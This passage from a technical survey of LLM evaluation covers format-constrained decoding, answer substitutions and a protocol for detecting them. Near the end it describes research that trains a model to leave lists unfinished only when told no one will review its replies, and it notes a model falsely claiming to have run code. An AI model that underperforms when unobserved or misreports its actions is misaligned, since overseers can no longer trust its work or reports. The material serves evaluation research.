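| Wrong answer in a valid format | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Without enforcement, 38.5% of replies had a visible format error. With enforcement, the share of valid but wrong answers rose by almost exactly that amount. The strict scores were 12.0% and 11.0%, so someone who saw only those would think little had changed.

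A strict schema would hide substitutions in the same way. In the earlier example of 200 colouring problems, 50 replies were unrun programs. Under the schema, all 50 would become lists of colours, and those with clashes would count as ordinary wrong colourings. The recorded rate of code in place of an answer would fall to zero even if the model's tendency to write code had not changed.

The change can also matter outside a benchmark. Ray had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the JSON was valid, but 91.5% of the entries were correct when the prompt asked for JSON and only 48.0% when the software enforced it. All 104 wrong entries in the enforced version had the wrong duration. For one 30-minute meeting, the model booked 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept without an error.

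### Why a mask can produce filler

The software blocks tokens that would immediately break the format, whether or not the reply is heading towards a sensible answer. Suppose 60% of a model's replies to the ring problem start by copying the sample, and 99% of those stop after three colours. The other 40% give a full colouring. If the software blocks the early stop, 60% of replies still start with the copied sample, and most of those now end in filler.

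Suppose you let the model answer freely and throw away every invalid reply. More than 98% of the remaining replies come from the group that was going to give a full colouring anyway. Lee and colleagues describe methods, called *grammar-aligned decoding*, that aim for this second result. The methods approximate it because sampling this way exactly is impractical.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

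In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that format restrictions reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks. *JSON mode*, which makes a model return JSON, was the strictest setting they tested for most models and usually did worst. On the Last Letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put its answer before its reasoning in every reply, so the reasoning couldn't inform the answer.

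Their results on other tasks were less negative. JSON mode often matched or beat free text on classification, where the model picks from a fixed set of labels. They also tested GPT-4o mini with a strictly enforced schema, and the model scored about 3 points lower than with free text on school mathematics, 1 point lower on tracking shuffled objects and 3 points higher on Last Letter.

Parsing failures may explain one of the largest drops. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on the mathematics problems in free text and 23.4% when the prompt specified JSON fields. Tam and colleagues report that 60% of Haiku's JSON replies to these problems couldn't be parsed, although they say that parsing errors weren't the main reason for the differences between formats.

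.txt, the company that develops the constrained-decoding library Outlines, published a reply in November 2024. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, pointed out that the prompts for free text and JSON were different. One of the JSON prompts said "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. Kurt rewrote the prompts and ran Llama 3 8B again:

| Task | Unconstrained | Constrained |
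|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The differences are small, though Kurt calls this a clear win for constrained decoding. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so a 4-point difference is six questions. Kurt's schema also limited the answer to four capital letters, which helped the constrained version.

The blog post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* rechecked these tests with prompts that no longer made the unconstrained model write JSON, and the unconstrained version then did slightly better on GSM8K. Despite its title, the post agrees with .txt's general conclusion for these three tasks.

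Early tests mixed together the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it. Lee and colleagues later separated them by giving open-weight models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone.

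They think that asking for a format changes how the model reasons in its visible reply. The formatted replies were shorter than the free-form ones in 71% of cases, and answers went from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. But in their comparison of closed models, most of the newer ones lost little or no accuracy when prompted to use a format.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that enforcing the format can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the format allows that answer. The probability of writing the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At each step, the software divides the token's probability by Z, the total probability of all the tokens the format allows. Z is at most 1, so none of these probabilities can fall.

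The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, so it applies to the strict score. It doesn't rule out a drop in the share of replies that contain the right answer in any format, and it doesn't cover a constraint that changes the reasoning.

The strict score fell by 43.5 points in Ray's calendar test, so one of the conditions must have failed. For instance, the schema may have required the fields in a particular order, even though an ordinary parser would accept any order.

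### Reasoning first and constraining last

A format constraint can't interfere with the reasoning if it starts only after the reasoning is finished. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the model writes freely until it is about to end its reply. The software then blocks the end token and makes the model add a JSON object with the final answer, which usually takes 5 to 20 extra tokens.

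On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 48.9% when it had to reason inside JSON, 66.2% with free text alone, and 77.9% with this method. The reasoning was identical in the last two, so the 11.7-point difference between them came entirely from how the software obtained the answer.

Switching too early can lower accuracy. An earlier version also switched when the model wrote an opening curly bracket, which can appear in ordinary mathematical working. This cut the reasoning short and lowered the GSM8K score by more than 30%.

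In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) had the model write an unconstrained draft, then a constrained answer based on it. With this method, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 39.0% on GSM8K, up from 15.2% with ordinary constrained decoding.

Lee and colleagues also had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second pass. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. Letting the model think before giving a formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but worsened it in 11. In some cases, the two-pass answers were up to 15 points more accurate than the original free text. Reformatting alone shouldn't do that, so the second pass may have corrected some answers or made them easier to extract.

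The second pass could also hide a partial output by completing it, just as a language model used as an extractor can. When the same model does both steps, the completed answer should count toward its score, but the final object no longer shows that the first pass stopped early.

Reasoning that never ends is another problem. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), which applies the method to marking up passages of text, starts the constraint at the marker that closes the reasoning. If the reasoning exceeds the length limit, the answer is empty, but empty answers are easy to count. Forcing an answer at a set limit, as Twist and colleagues did, could turn unfinished reasoning into a plausible guess.

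### When JSON changes the task

Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, compared two ways to use a language model for planning. The model either wrote the plan itself or translated the problem into JSON that a conventional planning program could use to find one. The problems involved actions that need certain information and produce more, such as a service that needs an employee's ID and returns an address.

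Kang generated 2,296 fairly easy problems and tested nine open-weight models. The best one produced a valid plan for 86% of the problems that had a solution, and the shortest possible plan for 69%. Translation into JSON succeeded less often. Kang suggests that the extra step may make the task harder and that models may do better going straight from the description to the plan.

This is weak evidence that JSON itself harms reasoning. A translation has to include every action, input and known value, whereas a plan may need only a few of them. The planning prompt also had the model give an explanation before the plan, while the translation prompt had it write JSON straight away. Kang only requested the JSON and checked it afterwards, so the experiment didn't test constrained decoding. The result does show that making output machine-readable doesn't necessarily make it easier for a model to produce.

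### Keeping an unconstrained run

When software has to parse the answer, the best-supported approach is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer, using a schema that closely fits the task. The software still needs a verifier, because the constraint doesn't make the answer correct.

A benchmark should also run the same problems without the constraint and keep the raw replies. In the colouring example, 80 of the 200 free replies had no complete colouring, so the score could be anywhere between 45% and 85%. A constrained run would produce colourings for those 80 problems too. If 60 of them were legal, and the graphs were large enough to make lucky guesses unlikely, the model could evidently solve many of the problems it had seemed to avoid. If almost none were legal, the constraint would mostly have replaced visible substitutions, such as code, with colourings that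 only fill the required format.

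## Which test designs detect the failure?

To find out why a model avoided an answer it could have given, an evaluator has to change one thing at a time and see which change makes the model give the answer. Comparing runs with and without a format constraint doesn't show the cause. The protocol below combines checks from several benchmarks, none of which uses all of them.

| Step | Explanation it can rule out |
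|---|---|
| 1. Solve every problem and measure the answer's length | The problem was impossible, or the answer didn't fit |
| 2. Label each reply by type, then score it | The low score comes only from wrong objects |
| 3. Ask for the object, for a program, and for either | The model doesn't know a method |
| 4. Swap the sample answer | Matches with the sample are coincidences |
| 5. Increase the size in steps | Size has nothing to do with the failure |
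| 6. After a substitution, ask again for the object alone | The model can't produce the object |
| 7. Check some replies by hand | The software mislabelled the replies |

### Solvable problems and answers that fit

For graph colouring, step 1 is to run a solver on every graph, write each colouring in the required format and count the tokens. The token limit also has to leave room for the model's reasoning.

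Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MATHCONSTRUCT*, did most of this for 121 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object, such as a matrix with certain properties. Each problem has a verifier and a function that computes a valid answer, which proves that one exists. They reviewed any problem whose answer was longer than 4,000 characters, so that writing a long text wouldn't be the main difficulty. They still had to drop five problems later and correct the verifiers for another five.

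They also gave a language model the solution to each problem and checked that the model could return it correctly. This tested the formatting instructions and the software, but it would also help detect substitutions. Suppose the prompt contains a correct colouring of 500 vertices and the model only has to put it in the required format. If the model still stops after 120 vertices, the difficulty of colouring the graph can't be the reason.

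Evaluators should also check that the limits they set actually apply. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) requested a limit of 4,096 tokens, but its software couldn't enforce it. Depending on the model, between 7% and 63% of replies ran past the limit, and none was cut off.

A ten-minute time limit affected the results. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 often exceeded it, mostly on puzzles that were hard for them, and the researchers first scored them without those puzzles. After the researchers ran the puzzles again and recovered 12 replies from Kimi and 26 from Grok, Kimi's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.9% and Grok's from 55.0% to 50.6%.

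### Labels before scores

In step 2, the evaluator labels each reply as a complete object, an unrun program, a copied sample, a partial output, a refusal or an empty reply, and marks truncations separately. The labeller shouldn't know whether the answer is correct, because knowing could influence the label.

GraphArena's results for code show why missing answers need a separate count. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o and a DeepSeek-V2 model write and run programs, and concluded that this reduced answers that break the rules. On large NP-complete problems, DeepSeek's share of such answers fell from 58.1% to 37.5%, but its share of answers that obeyed the rules also fell, from 40.9% to 23.4%. The remainder, presumably missing answers, rose from 1.0% to 39.1% for DeepSeek and from 3.0% to 17.8% for GPT-4o. Some of these programs may have crashed or printed unreadable output.

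Newer benchmarks use finer labels, though few of them isolate substitutions:

- *MindTopo* (2026) has a category for failures of format and compliance, which it keeps apart from failures of ability. The category covers prose in place of a number, several candidate answers, and no final answer. It also covers final answers that contradict the model's own conclusion, which are a different problem.
- *TopoBench* (2026) has an "Incomplete Output" label for replies without a complete, valid final answer. A half-finished grid would fit, but so would a program.
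- Balunović and colleagues separate answers that their software can't parse, missing solutions, claims that no solution exists, wrong formats and incorrect objects. Alibaba's QwQ claimed that no solution existed in 13% of its errors. Because of the checks in step 1, they could safely count these as errors.

Labelling can also show that missing answers have little effect on scores. On the planning puzzles in *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026), leaving out malformed and rule-breaking first answers raised models' success rates by at most 4.8 points and didn't change their ranking.

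A single reply, such as a program followed by half a colouring, can fit several labels. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of errors in mathematics, handles this by having Claude Sonnet 5 quote evidence for each type of failure or write "none". Claude Sonnet 5 inspects every reply, so differences between the tested models can't come from a change of inspector. The quotations make the labels easier to check by hand. If an evaluator wants the label percentages to add up to 100%, they need to decide in advance which label takes priority.

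### Three contracts for the same problem

Step 3 gives the model each problem three times, in separate conversations:

- *Object only.* "Return one colour per vertex. A program does not count as an answer."
- *Program only.* "Return a function that takes a graph and finds a legal colouring." The evaluator then runs the function.
- *Free choice.* "Return a legal colouring or a program that finds one."

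This resembles the code prompts in DSR-Bench, except that any code the model chose to write there still had to lead to a result. The first contract explicitly rules out programs, which helps test whether the original wording was unclear. If the model then stops writing programs, the original wording was at least part of the cause.

The program-only replies show whether the model can produce a working method, and the free-choice replies show which form of answer it tends to give. Suppose it writes a program for 70% of the problems when it can choose and for 25% when the contract requires the object only. The contract then makes programs less frequent but doesn't eliminate them.

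The evaluator should run each program on several new graphs as well as the original. A program that only prints a stored colouring will usually fail on the new ones.

An evaluator learns less from program-only replies when programs can't easily solve the task. Balunović and colleagues let models run Python up to four times per problem, which roughly doubled most models' accuracy at about five times the cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still solved just 17% of the problems, up from 5%. When the researchers told it to write a program that tries every possibility, it solved 9.9%. For small colouring problems, where a standard search works, a wrong program is better evidence that the model doesn't know a method.

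### Swapping the sample answer

Lasik and colleagues found that models favoured the sample letter in a prompt for Polish medical exams, but their new set-up changed several things at once. An evaluator can instead swap the sample and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Let sample X be the triangle coloured A=1, B=2, C=3, and sample Y the same triangle coloured A=3, B=1, C=2. The evaluator gives the model 200 larger graphs twice, once with each sample, and counts how often it returns only X.

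Suppose the model returns X in 18 replies (9%) when the sample in the prompt is X, and in 2 replies (1%) when the sample is Y. The excess is 8 percentage points. Counting all 18 replies as copies would slightly overstate the copying, because the model also returned X twice without seeing it in the prompt.

The difference could be chance, so it needs a significance test. The two sets of replies are for the same graphs, which makes *McNemar's test* suitable. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare two language models on the same Yiddish words. The test looks only at the graphs where the result changed:

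- *b* is the number of graphs for which the model returned X only when X was the sample.
- *c* is the number for which it returned X only when Y was the sample.

If the model never returned X for the same graph both times, b is 18 and c is 2. The test ignores the other 180 graphs. If the sample made no difference, each of the 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 is

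2 × (1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0004

where 1, 20 and 190 are the numbers of ways to get zero, one and two heads in 20 tosses. Chance is therefore a poor explanation.

The totals of 18 and 2 don't determine b and c. If both graphs that gave X with sample Y also gave it with sample X, the split is 16 to 0 and the probability is about 0.00003. The conclusion is the same here, but it might change in a closer case, so the evaluator has to keep the results for each graph.

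An approximate 95% interval for the excess, with n graphs, is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 18 and c = 2, this gives 8 points plus or minus about 4. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the exact coin-toss calculation when fewer than 25 results changed and an approximation when there are more. An evaluator who tests many models and samples will find some differences by chance. Yang and Wang used the same test to compare prompts for their engineering problems and adjusted their results for all 40 tests they ran.

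Individual replies can change even when the prompt doesn't. Sharma and colleagues ran 215 puzzles twice with identical prompts on two models. Accuracy moved by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong, and a similar number went the other way. A single reply that changes after the swap is therefore weak evidence of copying. Running each version of the prompt twice would show how many replies change when the prompt stays the same.

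The evaluator should also count how often the model returns Y. If the model copies samples in general, it should return Y more often when Y is the sample. If this happens only with X, the effect may be specific to a colouring that starts 1, 2, 3, which the model might already favour.

Counting exact copies can miss other effects of a sample. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes prompts that asked for writers' ages but included sample answers containing dates. For writers who had died, the model also returned dates, such as 1814 for Lermontov, who died at 26. When the samples contained no dates, it gave their ages. The model had copied the type of information in the sample rather than the answer itself. These are individual examples with no overall rate, but they suggest a second swap, in which the sample colouring is replaced with another type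 of answer, such as the number of colours used.

### Larger problems in small steps

If a model writes a program instead of the answer as often for five-vertex rings as for 500-vertex rings, neither answer length nor problem difficulty can be the main cause, and a habit or unclear instructions about what to return are more likely. If the programs appear only above 40 vertices, size matters, but this result alone doesn't show whether the cause is length or difficulty, because larger rings need longer answers and may also be harder to solve.

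Two series of graphs can help to distinguish a model that abbreviates to save space from one that writes code when it can't find a colouring. A ring is easy to colour at any size, so larger rings mostly test the effect of answer length. A graph with 30 vertices and many connections can be hard to colour even though the answer is short. The model that abbreviates should have more trouble with the rings, and the model that writes code should have more trouble with the dense graphs.

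Published tests usually make the problem harder and the answer longer at the same time. Tang and colleagues found that on one graph task, GPT-4o broke the rules in 16% of its answers with 5 nodes and over 80% with 30. Balunović and colleagues made 24 versions of each of ten problems, from trivial to impractically large. A Gemini 2.0 model solved nearly all the smallest ones and did worse as the answers got longer. Balunović and colleagues attribute the decline to long replies and operations on large numbers, but their test doesn't show how much each contributed.

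Testing several versions of a problem is also useful when the versions are similar in size. Across the full set of 455 versions, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 60.5%, but it solved every version of only 41.3% of the problems. (These models are now old, and GPT-5 later averaged 82.0%.) The same approach would work for substitutions. If a model returns a colouring for one version of a graph and a program for an almost identical one, its choice of reply isn't very stable, and testing only one version per problem could give a misleading substitution rate.

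### Asking once more

If a model returns something other than the requested object, step 6 is to send one more message in the same conversation, such as "Return only the colouring, with one colour per vertex."

Sharma and colleagues used a follow-up like this in Puzzling-Bench, a collection of 23,777 puzzles from the website Puzzling Stack Exchange. They tested nine models on 255 of the puzzles and told each model to end its reply with a line starting "ANSWER:". If the line was missing, they sent a second request that included the end of the model's first reply and told the model to commit to an answer without further reasoning.

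Eight of the nine models included the answer line in their first reply on 96–100% of puzzles. Grok 4.7 included it on only 94 of 235 (40%) and answered the other 141 after a second request. Some of Grok's first replies may have contained an answer in another form, so the share of missing lines isn't a substitution rate.

Grok's published score of 51.1%, or about 120 correct answers out of 235, includes both attempts. Even if all 94 answer lines from its first attempt were correct, at least 26 correct answers must have come from the second. Its strict score on the first attempt was therefore at most 40%. The researchers recorded how they obtained each answer and released the data, so readers can calculate the two scores separately.

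Their request included the statement that the model's earlier attempt "was cut off", although no reply had been truncated, and it allowed guessing. The false statement could change what the model does next, and guesses make it harder to tell whether the model had worked out the answer. It would be better to ask for the object without saying why it was missing.

A second request also gives the model extra computation, since it can write more tokens, reread its own program and fix mistakes. A correct second answer therefore doesn't prove that the model could have given that answer the first time, and evaluators should score it separately. *Seeing Is Not Planning* reports both success on the first answer and success within five answers. In three runs on 180 puzzles, GPT-6.1 Terra solved 22–24% with its first answer and 39–41% within five.

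Balunović and colleagues gave models up to two chances to correct an answer that the software couldn't read. They report that this improved o3-mini's accuracy by 15%, and their main results include the corrected answers. In another test, they also told o3-mini what was mathematically wrong with its answers, and its score rose from 60.5% to 66.9%. A follow-up meant to recover a missing object shouldn't include such mathematical hints.

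The evaluator can also run the original prompt again in a new conversation to see how much the follow-up request itself helps. In the earlier example of 200 colouring problems, the model returned 90 correct colourings and 50 unrun programs. Suppose the follow-up produces correct colourings for 30 of those 50 problems, while running the original prompt again produces them for 12. Asking for the colouring with the program still in view would then have fixed 18 more failures than another attempt did. The first-attempt score stays at 45%, and the score after the follow-up is 60%.

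### Reading the results together

The first column of this table comes from the program-only contract in step 3, and the next two come from the object-only contract and the follow-up.

| Program | Object at first | Object when asked again | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Missing | Correct | The model can produce the object, at least with a second chance. A habit or an unclear contract probably caused the substitution. |
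| Correct | Missing | Wrong | The model knows a method but can't reliably carry it out in text. |
| Correct | Missing | Still missing | Undecided. A smaller problem or a constrained final answer may help. |
| Wrong | Missing | Correct | The model can find the object without a working program. |
| Wrong | Missing | Wrong | There is no sign that the model can solve the problem. |
| Correct | Wrong | Not asked | This is an ordinary error, not a substitution. |

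The first two rows are the most important to separate, because a clearer prompt might fix the first and probably wouldn't fix the second.

A single problem can land in the wrong row by chance, so the evaluator should use many problems and count how many fall in each row at each problem size. A model's results might fall mostly in the first row for small graphs and in the second for large ones. That would suggest that the model writes programs by default at every size, and that on large graphs this default hides a real limit on its ability.

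### Checking by hand

The hand check in step 7 should include replies from each label, even the wrong colourings, because copied samples with a few added colours could be given that label. It should cover more than a few replies per label, because even if a person finds no mistakes in 20 replies with one label, the true error rate for that label could still be as high as about 14%.

The check should cover the answer key or verifier as well as the replies. Sharma and colleagues had a person review 50 reference answers that a language model had extracted from the puzzle website. Forty-six were correct, two contained extra text and two could not be confirmed. Their earlier rule, which took the first hidden passage of the accepted solution as the answer, was wrong for five of the same 50 puzzles.

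Balunović and colleagues built a small web application that shows the problem, the model's reply, the software's feedback and the final verdict together. They used it to find correct solutions in formats that their software couldn't read. It would also make it easy to spot a program or a copied sample labelled as a wrong answer.

### Models trained to stop early

A hand check works less well for counting the substitutions that the labelling software misses, especially if they are rare. One solution is to test the software on *positive controls*, cases already known to contain the failure.

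In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that could supply such cases. They gave Qwen3-8B tasks with 8 to 14 simple items, such as messages to sort or phrases to translate. If the developer's instructions said that nobody would review the replies, the replies in the training examples covered about 25–60% of the items and then stopped. Otherwise they covered every item. In one example, the user asks the model to sort ten customer-support messages into categories, and the reply sorts six and ends without comment.

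They also trained a matching control model on the same kinds of requests, always with complete answers. The other model ends its own replies, so its unfinished lists should look like natural partial outputs rather than truncated ones.

They scored the replies by counting the items requested, N, and the items completed, K:

score = min(100, 250 × (N − K) / N)

A complete list scores 0, and a list with at least 40% of its items missing scores 100. Placeholders such as "same pattern" don't count as completed items, and an early stop scores the same whether or not it is announced. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to report cut-offs caused by a token limit separately. It sometimes failed to cap the score at 100, so the researchers recalculated the scores from its counts, which is a good reason to store the counts as well as the score.

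The researchers wanted to find the hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it. They first tried ten prompts designed to make a model reveal its behaviour, for instance by starting a confession for it to complete. They ran each prompt 100 times on each model, but the results didn't distinguish the trained model from its control. These prompts asked about the behaviour and didn't give the models lists to complete, so their failure is only weak evidence about how well software that counts items in real replies would work.

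Kane and colleagues then tried *limited-parameter finetuning*. They trained both models briefly on 450 examples of unfinished lists, but let the training change only a random share of each model's numerical parameters. A model that already has the habit should pick it up more easily. The method separated the trained model from its control, most clearly when the training could change 10–50% of the parameters.

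The method worked less well without a matching control. When Kane and colleagues could change only 5% of the parameters, none of their five trained models became very good at leaving lists unfinished, not even the one that already had the habit. They suspect the list format was responsible, because the other hidden behaviours they tested were in ordinary prose.

The method also detected a natural behaviour related to code-for-answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes outputs false claims that it has run code when it can't run any. With 5% of the parameters, the method reached 64% of the level that full training produced for this behaviour, and 0% for two unrelated behaviours.

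### What a detector's errors would mean

The trained models can also test a simpler detector, such as the labelling software from step 2. The evaluator would collect unfinished lists from the trained model and complete lists from the control, and confirm each one by counting the items. Suppose the software flags 180 of 200 unfinished lists and 10 of 200 complete ones:

- Its *false-negative rate* is 10%. These are early stops that it misses, so the evaluator would count them as complete or as ordinary wrong answers.
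- Its *false-positive rate* is 5%. These are complete lists that it reports as unfinished, which make the model look as if it stops early more often than it does.

With both rates, the evaluator can correct the measured share of early stops. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) use a standard formula, which amounts to

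true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

If the software flags 12% of a new model's replies, the estimated rate of early stops is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 8.2%. In 1,000 replies, the software would find 74 of the 82 early stops. It would also flag 46 complete replies, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. If only 1% of replies really stopped early, about 85% of the flags would be wrong.

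A checker with a high false-negative rate is especially misleading when it finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked conversations with a transaction agent and caught only about a fifth of the known types of problem. If a checker like that reports a failure rate of 0%, the true rate could still be high.

The correction also assumes that the error rates measured on the checked replies hold for the new ones. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the formula to a comparison between two prompts, and the corrected difference could have been anywhere from −0.146 to +0.197. Checking more replies would have narrowed this range, but wouldn't have shown that the error rates held for the new replies.

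A serious concern with testing on models trained to stop early is that their failures are easy to detect. Their lists are usually missing at least 40% of the items, whereas a model without this training might leave out only 3 of 500 vertices. Detection software with low error rates on the trained models could still miss most of these smaller omissions.

Evaluators can make other positive controls without training a model. The program-only replies from step 3 can serve as known programs, and pasting the sample answer into a reply makes a known copy. Deleting 1, 5 or 50 colours from a correct answer for 500 vertices would show how small a gap the software can detect.
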